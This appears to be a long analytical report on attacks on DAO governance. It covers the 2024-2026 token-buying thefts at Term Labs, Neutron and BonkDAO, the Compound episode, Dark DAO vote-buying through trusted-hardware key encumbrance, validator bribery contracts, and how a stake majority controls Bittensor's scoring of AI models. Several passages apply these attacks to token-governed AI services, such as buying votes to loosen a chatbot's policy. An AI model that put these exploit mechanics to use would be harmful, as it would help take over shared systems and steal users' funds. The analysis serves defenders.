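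*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) proposes limiting AI agents to a fixed fraction of a DAO's total voting power, and notes that no DAO currently enforces such a limit. Event Horizon's 7 million ARB was about 2% of all delegated ARB in 2025, and the 100,000 ARB that L2BEAT proposed would have been about 0.03%. A DAO can limit what it lends to a project that openly uses agents, but a general cap would be much harder to enforce because a wallet run by an agent looks the same as one run by a person.

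### Paying delegates to vote well

If cheap votes come from holders who do not take part, a DAO could pay delegates to study proposals and vote on them, as Arbitrum already does. Areta supported cutting these payments by about 40%, because delegates had less work, and adding a reward for the largest delegates when they vote. The reward encourages turnout, but a delegate can collect the money without reading the proposals.

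Beccuti and Schneider (2026), in *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, ask whether a better payment rule could encourage delegates to research proposals and vote honestly. Each delegate in their model chooses how much effort to put into finding out whether a proposal is good. The delegate's information is right half the time with no effort and always right with maximum effort. More effort also attracts more delegated votes. The delegates care only about their pay and the cost of their effort, and the DAO never learns for certain which choice was correct.

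Spreading a fixed budget across many delegates makes their decisions worse. Suppose good and bad proposals are equally common, and the budget can pay for two delegates to become perfectly informed. If three delegates share it equally, each is right at most 83% of the time and their majority at most 93%. With 101 delegates, each is right only 51% of the time, and the majority about 58%. The DAO could get better decisions for half the money by paying one delegate to become perfectly informed, but a briber would then have only one person to persuade.

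One of the two ways compared for dividing the budget is proportional sharing, which pays delegates in proportion to their voting weight, however they vote. This rewards effort, but once delegates know the answer, they have no financial reason either to vote honestly or to lie, so a bribe of even a dollar gives them a reason to lie.

Under the conditional rule, only delegates on the winning side are paid, and only if they are a majority of all delegates. A delegate who has good information and expects the others to vote honestly now earns more on average by voting honestly too. Beccuti and Schneider show that this rule can motivate delegates to put in as much effort as proportional sharing does, and sometimes more. But it can also reward delegates for all voting the same way regardless of what they know.

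No payment rule can make honesty strictly more profitable in every situation. Suppose 80% of proposals are good, and all but one of the delegates have done so little research that they always vote yes. The remaining delegate has studied the proposal and may know that it is bad. Since the others will vote yes either way, this delegate's pay depends only on their own vote, not on whether it is right. The delegate therefore has a reason to approve bad proposals if yes pays more, or to reject good ones if no pays more. Only equal pay avoids both problems, but it gives the delegate no financial reason to vote honestly.

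Because the conditional rule pays people for agreeing with the majority, it is also open to the P + epsilon attack that Buterin described against SchellingCoin. Suppose 101 delegates have equal voting weight, and those who vote with the majority split $10,100. Each of them earns the most, about $198, when the vote splits 51 to 50. A briber can promise $199 to everyone who votes for a bad proposal, payable only if it fails. If all 101 vote for it, the proposal passes, the briber owes nothing, and the DAO pays each delegate $100.

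## Buying a majority outright in the token attacks of 2024 to 2026

Someone who buys tokens on an exchange doesn't have to give a reason, whereas someone who rents votes or bribes delegates needs a willing seller, who may refuse if the plan is obviously harmful. In three attacks between July and September 2026, unknown buyers acquired enough votes to pass a hostile proposal and take assets that the vote controlled.

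### Term Labs: 90% of the votes for half an ether

Customers of Term Finance, a lending service run by Term Labs, deposited ETH or the stablecoin USDC in vaults, and outside managers lent the money out. Depositors could vote to veto a manager's changes, but only if they had first "wrapped" their vault shares, or exchanged them for voting tokens. According to Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover*, five veto votes between August 2025 and June 2026 drew no votes, and the main ETH vault had only one eligible voter, who held 0.05 wrapped shares.

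On 17 August 2026 the attacker deposited 0.5 ETH in that vault and wrapped the resulting 0.4852 shares, which gave them 90.66% of the votes. Sentora's *Governance as an Attack Surface* values the deposit at about $951. Four days later the attacker put $5 into each of five USDC vaults, where nobody else had wrapped any shares.

Rekt's *Term Labs* reports that anyone could submit a proposal, which needed 50% support and 5% participation to pass. Term Labs measured participation against wrapped shares, so the attacker met that requirement alone. Five percent of all the shares in the ETH vault would have been about 146 ETH, or roughly $350,000, which is much more than $951 but far less than the nearly $7 million the vault held.

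The attacker copied the proposal's title, "Veto strategy vault parameter change", from the managers' routine notices. The vault had a timelock, a compulsory delay between a vote and its effect, but the proposal's first action cut this delay from seven days to zero. Later actions recalled the vault's ETH and sent it to the attacker. All of this was public for six days (Sawinyh, 2026, *Term Finance*). The attacker carried out the proposal 12 seconds after voting closed, taking 2,842 ETH, and drained about $1.68 million from the USDC vaults 22 minutes later.

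More than an hour after the theft, the largest depositor wrapped 2,837 shares, almost the entire ETH vault. If the depositor had wrapped them before the attack, the attacker could not have won. Depositors saved two other ETH vaults by taking similar action.

Only wrapped shares carried votes, so the attacker's 0.4852 shares could be a majority of the votes while making up only 0.017% of the vault. Sawinyh, writing within hours of the theft, measured them against all shares and argued that the attacker never had a majority. He more convincingly blamed a system that relied on depositors to object when none of them was watching.

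### Neutron: votes staked twelve minutes before the deadline

Neutron is a blockchain that went into maintenance mode in June 2026. Other projects' applications still ran on it, and holders of its NTRN token could vote to change who controlled them. Toon (2026) reports in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* that in September an attacker bought $20,199 worth of NTRN and used it to pass a proposal called "AI Agent Takeover". The proposal gave the attacker control of two applications, Astroport and Drop, which together held about $9.5 million. Toon mentions no AI agent except in the proposal's name.

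Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026) reports that the vote was on a shortened timetable and that the attacker staked the tokens 12 minutes before it closed, which left opponents almost no time to respond.

People who could switch off the networks limited the theft, which the voting rules had failed to stop. A halt on Neutron trapped about $5 million. The attacker had moved some of the money to Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain, so its operators then stopped that network for nearly 25 hours and moved the attacker's coins there into a wallet under their joint control. White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, puts the amount that escaped at $1.8 million. The second halt also locked every Cosmos Hub user out for a day because of a vote on another network.

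### BonkDAO: buying 1% of the tokens to take 5%

BonkDAO manages a treasury of BONK, a cryptocurrency that began as an internet joke. QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026) describes how, on 30 June, an anonymous user submitted a plan to reform the DAO. The plan also promised rewards to people who voted yes, according to the security company Halborn. Its instructions included a transfer of 4.43 trillion BONK to a wallet the proposer controlled.

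The quorum was 1% of all BONK, or about 880 billion tokens. On 4 and 5 July a second wallet bought or borrowed 882 billion, just enough to meet it, for around $4.4 million. Rekt's *BonkDAO* reports that only seven wallets voted, while some 18,000 members did not. The treasury had no timelock, so the transaction that closed the vote on 6 July also moved the tokens out.

The 4.43 trillion tokens were about 5% of all BONK. A higher token price would not have deterred the attacker, because it would have raised the cost of the votes and the value of the treasury by the same proportion. At any price, the attacker could buy 1% of the tokens, use their votes to take 5%, and then sell the 1%.

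Rekt reports that the voting wallet began selling about an hour after the theft. Its 882 billion tokens were then worth about $3.8 million, so selling them all at that price would have cut the cost of the attack to roughly $600,000. Rekt's figure of $5.3 million for the sales is doubtful because it exceeds the value of the whole stake. The stolen tokens, about 5% of all BONK, are harder to sell. The attacker sent $188,000 of them to an exchange and moved the rest to a shared wallet labelled "BONK 2.0". Estimates of the loss range from $19.3 million to $21.2 million, but selling that many tokens would probably bring in less.

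### Compound: two defeats and a late surge

The buyers at Compound, a large lending service, had much more money and took months to prepare. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) identifies 29 wallets that accumulated Compound's token, COMP, over the four months before a vote in July 2024. The group bought most of the tokens on exchanges and borrowed another 118,000 through Compound itself. It held over 680,000 in all, while members of Compound's forum suspected it held about 325,000.

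The group made three proposals and lost the first two. Opponents cast fewer votes against each proposal than against the one before, probably because they expected the group to keep losing and saw no need to pay the fee for voting. In the third vote, 82% of the yes votes arrived in the last 34 minutes. The proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes.

The proposal would have sent 499,000 COMP to the group, whose leader goes by the name Humpy. *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024) values this at $24 million. At the same price, the tokens the group had bought were worth about $27 million, but the group still owned them, so it risked only a fall in their price.

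Nobody at Compound had the power to veto the result. According to the security company Sigma Prime, the two sides reached a compromise in which people who stake COMP would receive some of the profits, and the proposal was cancelled. Compound's members later appointed someone who could veto proposals. Sigma Prime adds that only 57 of the roughly 290,000 addresses holding COMP voted.

| Target | Spent on votes | What the vote controlled | Taken | Warning time |
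|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term Labs, August 2026 | About $976, including $25 for the USDC vaults | Vaults holding at least $8.5 million | $8.5 million | Six days for the ETH vault, two for the USDC vaults |
| Neutron, September 2026 | $20,200 | $9.5 million | $1.8 million | 12 minutes after the attacker staked the tokens |
| BonkDAO, July 2026 | $4.4 million, partly recoverable | A treasury of about $20 million | About $20 million, in BONK | Six days from the proposal, one or two from the purchase |
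| Compound, July 2024 | About $27 million of COMP, plus borrowed tokens | $24 million under the third proposal | Nothing, after a compromise | Two earlier attempts, but only 34 minutes for most of the yes votes |

### Why the token's price does not protect the treasury

Such attacks can be profitable because a majority of the tokens controlling $20 million may cost much less than that. A governance token usually gives its owner a vote, not a right to a share of the assets. Ordinary buyers pay for what they expect to receive, which may be much less than a majority could take. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, cite DigixDAO, whose treasury was worth more than all of its tokens. Its members voted to dissolve the DAO and divide the money among all token holders.

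Even if a DAO's tokens were worth as much as its treasury, control would cost less than the treasury holds, because a buyer only has to outvote the people who take part. In the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues examined, an average of 5% of all tokens voted. Suppose a DAO's treasury and its tokens are each worth $20 million. If 5% of the tokens vote against a theft, a buyer can defeat them with slightly more than $1 million of tokens, provided the quorum is no higher. The theft is profitable even if those tokens then become worthless. To make it unprofitable at that turnout, the tokens would have to be worth $400 million, or 20 times the treasury.

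The gap between the price of a majority and the value of the assets it controls is wider when those assets belong to people other than the token holders. The money at Term Labs belonged to depositors, nearly all of whom had no voting tokens, and the money on Neutron belonged to users of other projects. When a project declines, its token can lose most of its value while deposits remain in its contracts. The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026) also describes a March 2026 attempt on Moonwell, another lending service, in which tokens worth $1,800 were used to put $1.08 million at risk.

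Thin trading provides some protection, because a large order pushes up the price of a token that few people are selling. Feichtinger and colleagues found only two DAOs in which a buyer could have obtained, from the large exchange Uniswap, as many tokens as were usually used to vote. But they did not count exchanges run by companies, which the buyers at BonkDAO and Compound used. At Term Labs, no one had to sell, because depositing and wrapping created new votes.

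Some attackers use borrowed money. In 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion for the length of one transaction, gained two thirds of the votes at the stablecoin project Beanstalk, and made a profit of about $76 million. Many DAOs now prevent this by requiring a delay between a proposal and the start of voting.

Feichtinger and colleagues also expected attackers to avoid treasuries made up mostly of the DAO's own token, because an attack would reduce the token's value. That prospect did not deter the BonkDAO attacker. BONK fell by more than a tenth over the following day, but the tokens taken were still worth far more than the attacker had spent.

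### Common causes and missed warnings

Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 attacks and other incidents at DAOs between 2016 and early 2024. Fourteen involved control of a large number of tokens, nine exploited flaws in code, nine exploited human behaviour or confusing software, and four involved bribery. Some incidents fall into more than one group. Bribery may be undercounted, because a private bribe leaves less evidence than a purchase on a public blockchain.

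The seven risk factors identified for governance attacks include low turnout, easily bought tokens, a large treasury, poorly chosen voting rules and the lack of a reliable way to reach voters. The last matters most after a project has lost its audience. The DAO of Synthetify, a trading project, had been inactive since December 2022. In 2023, an attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months to see whether anyone was paying attention. Nobody else voted, so the attacker hid a transfer of the DAO's money in a later proposal and took $230,000.

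Members of Indexed Finance, another declining project, were more alert. In November 2023 they narrowly outvoted one attacker, but a second appeared within a week with more tokens. The members had meanwhile proposed to lock the remaining money forever, and the second attacker had bought tokens too late to vote on that plan. Both sides stood to lose everything, so the attacker accepted about $10,000 to withdraw.

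Pahari and colleagues reviewed the same 28 incidents and classified ten as attacks through acquired tokens. Five of the ten failed, and in each a trusted party could block the proposal. They also examined 48 large DAOs as they stood in 2024. Seven, including Uniswap, had all of Compound's weaknesses: anyone could quickly buy votes, nothing prevented a late surge, and nobody could veto the result.

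Large voters often buy tokens before ordinary proposals as well as before attacks. Cong and colleagues found that trading volume rose by 16.8% in the month before a proposal, by 52.5% among the top tenth of voters, and by 59.2% among proposal managers. The managers bought before proposals that raised the price, and earned 9.5% more than if they had traded shortly afterwards. The large voters bought whether the price later rose or fell, which suggests that they wanted the votes. Cong and colleagues caution that some of these trades may be transfers between one owner's wallets. Even so, a DAO that treated every large purchase as an attack would raise many false alarms.

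### A thinly traded token for an AI service

Suppose a chatbot has 500,000 users and its governance tokens are worth $200,000 in total. If 5% of the tokens vote, a buyer could outvote them with about $10,000 of tokens, or somewhat more if the purchase drove up the price. The number of users does not affect this cost. People might keep using the service long after investors lost interest in the token, as they did on Neutron.

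A hostile change could also be harder to spot in an AI system than at BonkDAO. QuillAudits recommends software that warns voters whenever a proposal would move money out of a treasury, but no equally simple check would catch one slanted sentence in a long system prompt.

Unlike the contents of a treasury, control over an AI setting can't be turned directly into money. Anyone can use stolen money, but only a few people would profit from a looser policy on medical advice, so there are fewer potential attackers. They also need the change to last. Suppose a supplement seller buys $10,000 of tokens and resells them for $6,000 after the vote, losing $4,000. If the new policy brings in $1,000 a week, the seller breaks even after four weeks. The other holders can prevent this by reversing the change sooner, but they would have to notice it first, and a chatbot recommending the wrong supplement is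 harder to notice than an empty treasury.

Some AI projects also control assets that are easier to sell. A buyer could vote to release a model's weights and build a competing product from them. If the same vote controls a treasury, a thief who wants only the money may gain control of the chatbot as well.

A buyer may also need other people to carry out the result. At Botto, one of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined, formal votes take place off the blockchain, and a trusted group has to implement them.

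## Secret vote buying through Dark DAOs

A Dark DAO hides both the sellers and the number of votes sold, so the other members may never learn that anyone paid for the result. By contrast, the buyers' token purchases at BonkDAO and Compound were publicly visible, and Votium and LobbyFi advertise what they sell.

### From a public contract to a hidden cartel

Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels proposed the idea in 2018, in the Hacking Distributed article that also presented the VOTECOIN contract. That contract works, but anyone can see how many votes it has bought. People who want to protect the blockchain may also be able to block the contract's transactions.

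The next step moves the purchase onto trusted hardware, such as Intel's SGX. This is a processor with a sealed area where the computer's owner can't read the data or change what the program does, though they can still switch the machine off. The chip can also prove to someone elsewhere which program it is running, a technique called remote attestation. A vote buyer can use this to check that a seller's wallet won't vote against the buyer's instructions, much as a film distributor can check that a customer's player won't copy a rented film.

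The seller installs a wallet that votes as the buyer wants but otherwise works normally. The seller can still spend the coins in it, but moving them out before the vote ends forfeits the bribe. The buyer's payment program also runs on trusted hardware, so the seller can check in advance that it will pay.

The last step joins many such machines into a network. The network counts the coins its members have pledged, but it can keep the total secret from everyone, including its creator. It can also wait until it has enough votes to win, so that nobody learns of failed attempts. Because all this happens outside the blockchain, the people who run the blockchain can't detect or stop it.

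Daian and his co-authors saw two practical obstacles. Intel would have to license the software, which it was unlikely to do for a malicious program, and flaws in the chip might let outsiders see into the sealed area.

*Perils of current DAO governance* (2024) describes a similar escalation from simple contracts to cartels that use trusted hardware. As Hacking Distributed explains, identity checks would not stop such a cartel because a verified voter can also install the buyer's wallet.

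### Lending a key for one vote

In 2023 Austgen and colleagues built a working Dark DAO. They had to solve a problem with signing keys, the secret numbers people use to approve both payments and votes on a blockchain. Vote sellers who handed over their keys could lose all their money, but if they kept them, they could take the bribe and then change their votes.

The solution is key encumbrance. Trusted hardware creates and keeps the key, so neither the seller nor the buyer sees it. Both can request signatures from the hardware, and a program approves or rejects each request. Suppose Dee, from the ten-holder DAO, sells a vote on one proposal. The program then rejects any ballot Dee writes on that proposal and signs the buyer's instead. Dee can still spend the tokens and vote on everything else, or sell the next vote to a different buyer.

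Austgen and colleagues say a Dark DAO needs three properties. Opacity means people watching the blockchain can't tell vote sellers from other voters. Fair exchange means the seller receives the bribe if and only if the buyer gets the vote. Bounded scope means the seller gives up nothing except the agreed vote and known fees.

The prototype buys votes on Snapshot, a website that hosted votes for more than 28,000 groups at the time. It runs on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain that operates entirely inside trusted hardware. Because Sapphire supplied the hardware, the team could write the Dark DAO as a smart contract in a common programming language. Using Sapphire also seems to avoid the need for a licence from Intel.

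| What the seller does | How often | Fee in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Creates an account with an encumbered key | Once | 0.123 cents |
| Accepts the rules for Snapshot votes | Once | 0.075 cents |
| Sells a vote | Every time | 0.086 cents |
| Collects the bribe | Every time | 0.044 cents |

A seller pays about a third of a cent in fees for the first sale and about an eighth of a cent for each later one. The buyer pays about two cents to set up the contracts. At the price LobbyFi charged in April 2025, a holder with 1,000 votes would earn about 50 cents, so the fees would deter almost nobody.

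The secrecy has limits. Austgen and colleagues assume that nobody breaks into the hardware, and they set aside information that leaks outside it, such as the sender and recipient of every transaction, which Sapphire publishes. A buyer must also publish an offer to attract sellers, so the DAO's defenders can see that someone is buying, though not how many people have accepted. The defenders could pose as buyers to learn the addresses of people who sell to them. But they would have to pay for those votes, which would encourage more people to sell, and the sellers could move their tokens to new addresses afterwards.

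Sellers might also try to cheat by signing a ballot before they hand over control. This is impractical on Snapshot because each ballot includes a code that depends on the proposal's exact wording and creation time. Where ballots are easier to predict, the hardware has to create the key itself and control it from the start.

### A token without its vote

Austgen and colleagues designed a simpler version, called Dark DAO Lite, for the many token holders who would not bother to set up a special account. Someone with technical skill deposits governance tokens and receives the same number of substitute tokens, which anyone can buy on an ordinary exchange. For each proposal, the program can auction all the deposited votes as a single bloc. Holders of the substitutes share the proceeds and can exchange their substitutes for the original tokens at any time.

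VOTECOIN covered a single vote whose direction its creator had already fixed, whereas these substitutes cover every vote the DAO holds. Someone who never votes loses nothing by holding them and earns a little extra. If the six silent members of the ten-holder DAO all made the exchange, a buyer who won an auction at 10 cents a vote would get 450 votes for $45, while Ada and Cy have only 325. The six members would not have to approve the sale or even know what the proposal was about.

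This version costs more to enter and hides less. In 2023 the deposit cost about $4.16 in Ethereum fees and the return exchange about $3.62. Everyone can see how many substitutes exist, and so roughly how many votes are for sale. Withdrawals also reveal addresses. If the program paid out the newest deposit first, a spy could deposit a token, wait for a stranger to do the same, and then withdraw the stranger's token and see which address it came from. The prototype pays out the oldest deposits first, which makes this harder, but whoever wins an auction can still read the addresses from the signed ballots.

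### How 16 votes become 128

Quadratic voting is meant to limit the power of large holders by giving each person votes equal to the square root of their tokens. Someone with 256 tokens gets 16 votes and someone with four gets two, so 64 times the tokens bring only eight times the votes. The rule fails if people can split their tokens among several accounts, so the organisers have to check that each person has only one.

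A Dark DAO can defeat quadratic voting even if identity checks are perfect. In an example from Austgen and colleagues, a holder with 256 tokens keeps four and lends four to each of 63 other people. Each of the 64 accounts has two votes, for a total of 128. The program that controls the keys makes the 63 people vote as agreed and return the tokens, so the lender doesn't have to trust them.

In general, spreading *n* tokens evenly over *k* accounts gives *k* × √(*n*/*k*) = √(*nk*) votes, which multiplies the holder's votes by √*k*. To get 128 votes from one account, the holder would need 16,384 tokens, which cost $163,840 at $10 each. With the Dark DAO, the holder uses the $2,560 of tokens they already own and pays $315 in bribes if each of the 63 people wants $5.

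This assumes the 63 accounts are otherwise empty. If each already held 12 tokens, four more would raise each account's weight only from about 3.5 votes to 4. The loan would add fewer votes, but the lender would also control the votes the account holders already had.

Quadratic voting can help a buyer who owns no tokens. In the ten-holder DAO, it would cut Ada's share of the votes from 25% to 16% and raise the share of each 75-token holder from 7.5% to 8.9%. If Cy asks for the same bribe as before, the buyer gets more voting power for the same money. Fábrega and colleagues note that this depends on how much members care. Those who follow the votes closely will probably ask for more once their ballots count for more, but inattentive members won't.

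### Profiting from a harmful vote

A Dark DAO can work without a briber. Austgen and colleagues describe one that bets against a token by selling it short, votes for something that will lower its price, and shares the profit.

Suppose two of the silent members in the ten-holder DAO, with 150 tokens between them, join Ben and Dee in voting for the looser refusal policy. It passes by 375 to 325, and the token falls from $10 to $6 after the scandal. The two members lose $600 on their own tokens. But if they had also sold 400 tokens short, they would make $1,600 on the short sale and come out $1,000 ahead. They could profit this way without caring about the policy itself, as long as it lowered the token's price enough.

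The plan depends on secrecy because other traders who saw the group gathering votes would sell first, and the price would fall before the group had placed its bet. Hacking Distributed proposes a "Fishy DAO" that alerts its members shortly before an attack. Members can check that an alert is real, but they can also forge alerts, so outsiders can't tell whether a leaked one is genuine. If too few people join, the Fishy DAO refunds them and disappears.

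The hedge fund that apparently profited from the failed buyout of Henderson Investment used a similar method without special technology. In a small DAO, placing a large enough bet might be harder than gathering the votes, because few people may be willing to lend the token or take the other side.

This kind of attack gives more people a motive to interfere with an AI system, because anyone who can bet against the token could profit from making the chatbot worse.

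### Suspicion without proof

A Dark DAO can also undermine trust in a vote without changing the result. Because it hides its size, members of the targeted DAO may suspect that it decided the vote even if it bought only a handful of ballots. Austgen and colleagues suggest that its operator could feed this suspicion by proving, for instance, that at least 10% of all tokens had joined, without revealing whose they were.

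A Dark DAO's operator may buy votes for an opponent to discredit the opponent's win. In an example from Hacking Distributed, Bob expects to lose an election to Alice, so he runs a Dark DAO that buys votes for her. When she wins, he can point to the bribery and call the result illegitimate. Alice can't prove that she would have won without those votes, or that she wasn't involved in buying them.

An AI developer could face the same difficulty after a close vote on a refusal policy. Carrying out the decision may serve a hidden buyer, but rejecting it because of a rumour of vote buying would give anyone who dislikes a future result a reason to start a similar rumour.

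### Measuring voting blocs

Vote sellers may be anonymous, but those who sell to the same buyer vote alike. Fábrega and colleagues propose a measure of decentralisation, Voting-Bloc Entropy (VBE), that takes this into account. Most earlier measures are based on how evenly individual accounts hold the tokens. VBE first groups holders whose interests match across a series of votes, with those who don't care about the votes forming their own bloc. It then measures how evenly the blocs hold the tokens.

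The general formula is VBE = *F*(*P*/∼*C*, tokens). *P* is the set of token holders, *C* is the rule for grouping them, *P*/∼*C* is the resulting set of blocs, and *F* is a measure of how evenly the tokens are spread. In the simplest version, only the largest bloc matters:

VBE = −log₂(tokens in the largest bloc ÷ all tokens)

The score is 0 if one bloc holds everything, 1 if the largest bloc holds half, and 2 if it holds a quarter. The ten-holder DAO would score 2 if every member were a separate bloc, because Ada, the largest holder, has 25% of the tokens. But the six silent members form a bloc with 45%, which lowers the score to 1.15. If a buyer bribed all six to vote with Ben and Dee, the combined bloc would hold 67.5% and the score would fall to 0.57. A measure based on individual accounts would not change, because no tokens would have moved.

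Nobody can observe voters' interests directly, so Fábrega and colleagues estimate them from voting records. They sort voters into three groups based on ten proposals at a time. On average, Optimism scored 0.99, Arbitrum 0.93 and the lending service Aave 0.54. At those scores, the largest bloc holds about half of the tokens at Optimism and 69% at Aave, although the researchers caution against direct comparisons between DAOs. They also tested the measure on Uniswap, which holds a preliminary vote to build agreement before the final one. As they expected, the score fell from 0.78 in the preliminary vote to 0.66 in the final vote.

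The measure can't distinguish bribery from honest agreement, because a score also falls when members unite behind a good proposal. A sudden drop is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that anyone sold a vote.

VBE also helps explain how decentralisation affects a briber. If a majority takes 501 tokens, a buyer whose own bloc holds 450 needs only 51 more, while one whose bloc holds 250 needs 251. Fábrega and colleagues prove that a higher VBE score means the briber has to win over more tokens or more people. Austgen and colleagues argue only informally that small holders are cheaper to bribe.

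Elsewhere in the same paper, they write that bribery becomes more expensive as a DAO decentralises. The two statements are compatible if the bribes themselves get cheaper while finding and organising the sellers gets more expensive. A Dark DAO mainly reduces the cost of finding and organising sellers. It could also make the pivotal bribe practical, since the main obstacle there is reaching enough voters.

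### Shared keys and bribed validators

*Liquefaction* (2024) applies key encumbrance to blockchain assets in general. Analysts usually assume that one person or organisation controls each address. With an encumbered key, one person could own the tokens at an address while another controls the votes attached to them, and the public record would not show it. *The On-Chain and Off-Chain Mechanisms of DAO-to-DAO Voting* finds that even without key encumbrance, current tools often fail to show whose interests lie behind a vote when one DAO votes in another.

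*Liquefaction* explains that blockchain assets suit this technique because whoever has the key has complete control, whereas a website can let an account's owner reset the password. A paid rater who sold access to an account on an AI company's website might therefore be able to take the account back. The hardware also has weaknesses. In a rollback attack, someone restores an earlier state of the system, which might erase a program's record that it had already sold a vote. Sapphire has built-in protection against rollback attacks.

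In *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain*, Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) built three smart contracts for bribing Ethereum's validators. Each validator locks up 32 ETH for the right to propose blocks of transactions and vote on which blocks to accept.

The first contract pays validators to vote against a block that the network has just received, so that the buyer's blocks replace it. The bribes total less than 0.09 ETH because each validator gives up only the tiny reward for one correct vote. The buyer must be next in line to propose two blocks, and enough validators must be willing to sell. By the researchers' formula, a buyer with a tenth of all the stake would need sellers with about 48% of the rest. Validators had locked up about $115 billion of ETH, but that sum protects Ethereum only against a lasting takeover. If the discarded block contained votes cast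 just before a DAO's deadline, those votes might arrive too late to count.

The second contract pays validators to leave, which increases the buyer's share of the remaining stake. This costs far more, because a validator who leaves gives up years of income. To go from 23.9% to 33% of the stake, enough to threaten the network's ability to keep running, a buyer would have to pay about 9.23 ETH per validator. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues calculate that the buyer would lose money without some outside gain, such as from disrupting Ethereum. Their contract also does not stop a validator from taking the bribe and rejoining from a new address. The third contract auctions influence over the random draw that decides who proposes future blocks.

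All three contracts are public, so anyone can see who takes the money. The researchers think cryptography could hide the participants, but they leave that to future work.

### How near is the threat?

As of late 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone using a Dark DAO to influence a real vote. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the result of a successful attack would look like any other vote result. But a buyer who needed votes from thousands of strangers would have had to advertise, and somebody would probably have noticed.

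Buyers also have easier options, such as the open markets that Colebrander and Nave describe. Secrecy will become more valuable if more DAOs discourage open purchases, as AGV did with its election rule.

Austgen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Dark DAOs were not yet a threat, because a few large holders controlled most DAOs and a briber could approach them directly. Partly for that reason, they published their code, hoping that communities would develop defences before they needed them. They did not expect technical difficulty to hold attackers back for long. One possible defence is to make voters prove that they know their whole key. In 2025 Fábrega and colleagues, a group including most of the same researchers, still thought that bribery "may not be especially useful" in such centralised bodies, but urged designers to prepare for large-scale bribery. Daian and colleagues had gone further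 in 2018, arguing in Hacking Distributed that communities should treat blockchain votes as signals of opinion and not let them decide anything directly.

The reassurance about large holders applies only where large holders exist. Key encumbrance also works on digital identities that give each person one vote, and Austgen and colleagues name Worldcoin as an example. If an AI developer used such identities to let a million verified people vote on a refusal policy, a briber would have no large holder to approach and would have to recruit a great many people at a few cents each, which a Dark DAO makes easier.

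## Purchased voting weight in the Bittensor AI network

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people to run AI services. Anyone can buy its tokens and stake them for a say in which services get paid, so buying influence doesn't require a Dark DAO. In 2026 the network was issuing about 3,600 new tokens a day, worth roughly $680,000 at the July price implied by Bittensor's *Root Reborn*.

The network consists of 128 markets called subnets. Each pays for one kind of service, such as answering prompts, translating text or storing files. Bittensor's main token is TAO, and since February 2025 each subnet has also had its own token, known as alpha.

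### From an answer to a payment

The owner of a subnet defines the task and how to test it. Providers, whom Bittensor calls miners, do the work. Each validator sends the miners test requests and divides a total score of 1 among them. About every 72 minutes, the blockchain combines the validators' scores and pays out newly issued alpha, the subnet's token. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, the usual split is 41% to miners, 41% to validators and the people who stake tokens behind them, and 18% to the owner.

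A validator's weight on a subnet is its staked alpha plus 0.18 times its staked TAO, and normally only the 128 validators with the most weight can score. Alpha is the cheaper way to influence a single subnet. On one subnet, Targon, an alpha token cost about 0.057 TAO, so a TAO spent on alpha bought almost 100 times as much weight as a TAO staked directly.

The rule for combining scores is called Yuma Consensus. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support, and cuts any higher score down to that cap. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* gives the formula:

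cap*ⱼ* = the highest *w* for which Σ*ᵢ* *Sᵢ* × [*Wᵢⱼ* ≥ *w*] ≥ κ

*Sᵢ* is validator *i*'s share of the stake, *Wᵢⱼ* is the score it gives miner *j*, and κ is normally 0.5. The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A miner's rank is *Rⱼ* = Σ*ᵢ* *Sᵢ* × min(*Wᵢⱼ*, cap*ⱼ*), and its share of the miners' pay is its rank divided by the sum of all ranks.

An example in Bittensor's documentation has three validators, here called Eli, Fay and Gus, who score three AI models.

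| | Stake | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli's scores | 40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Fay's scores | 35 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Gus's scores | 25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Cap | | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of miners' pay | | 26.1% | 41.0% | 32.8% |

Gus gives model C a score of 0.70, but he has only 25% of the stake. Fay gives it 0.30, and she and Gus together hold 60%, so the cap is 0.30 and Gus's extra 0.40 has no effect.

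### What 51 units of stake can buy

Suppose Gus is paid to promote model C. He keeps his scores the same and buys more stake.

| Stake Gus buys | His share of all stake | Model A's pay | Model B's pay | Model C's pay | Gus's share of validators' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 26.1% | 41.0% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| 49 | 49.7% | 23.2% | 38.7% | 38.1% | 46.1% |
| 51 | 50.3% | 13.4% | 26.7% | 59.9% | 67.3% |

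The first 49 units raise model C's pay by about five percentage points, and the next two raise it by almost 22. Once Gus has more than half of the stake, he sets the caps. If he gave model C a score of 1 and the other models nothing, the other models' caps would be zero, and model C would receive all of the miners' pay whatever Eli and Fay thought.

The last column shows who bears the penalty for unusual scores. Under the default settings, once scores have been stable for a day or two, a validator's pay is proportional to its stake multiplied by the sum of its scores after the cuts. Before the purchase, Gus's share of the pay is slightly smaller than his share of the stake. With a majority, he earns much more, and the penalty falls on the others. Eli still has 26.5% of the stake but gets only 14.2% of the validators' pay.

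Gus doesn't have to buy tokens if he can attract people who stake behind other validators. If Eli's backers moved 26 units to Gus, he would have 51% of the stake and model C would get about 61% of the pay. Gus could persuade them to move by taking a smaller commission, and they would still own their tokens.

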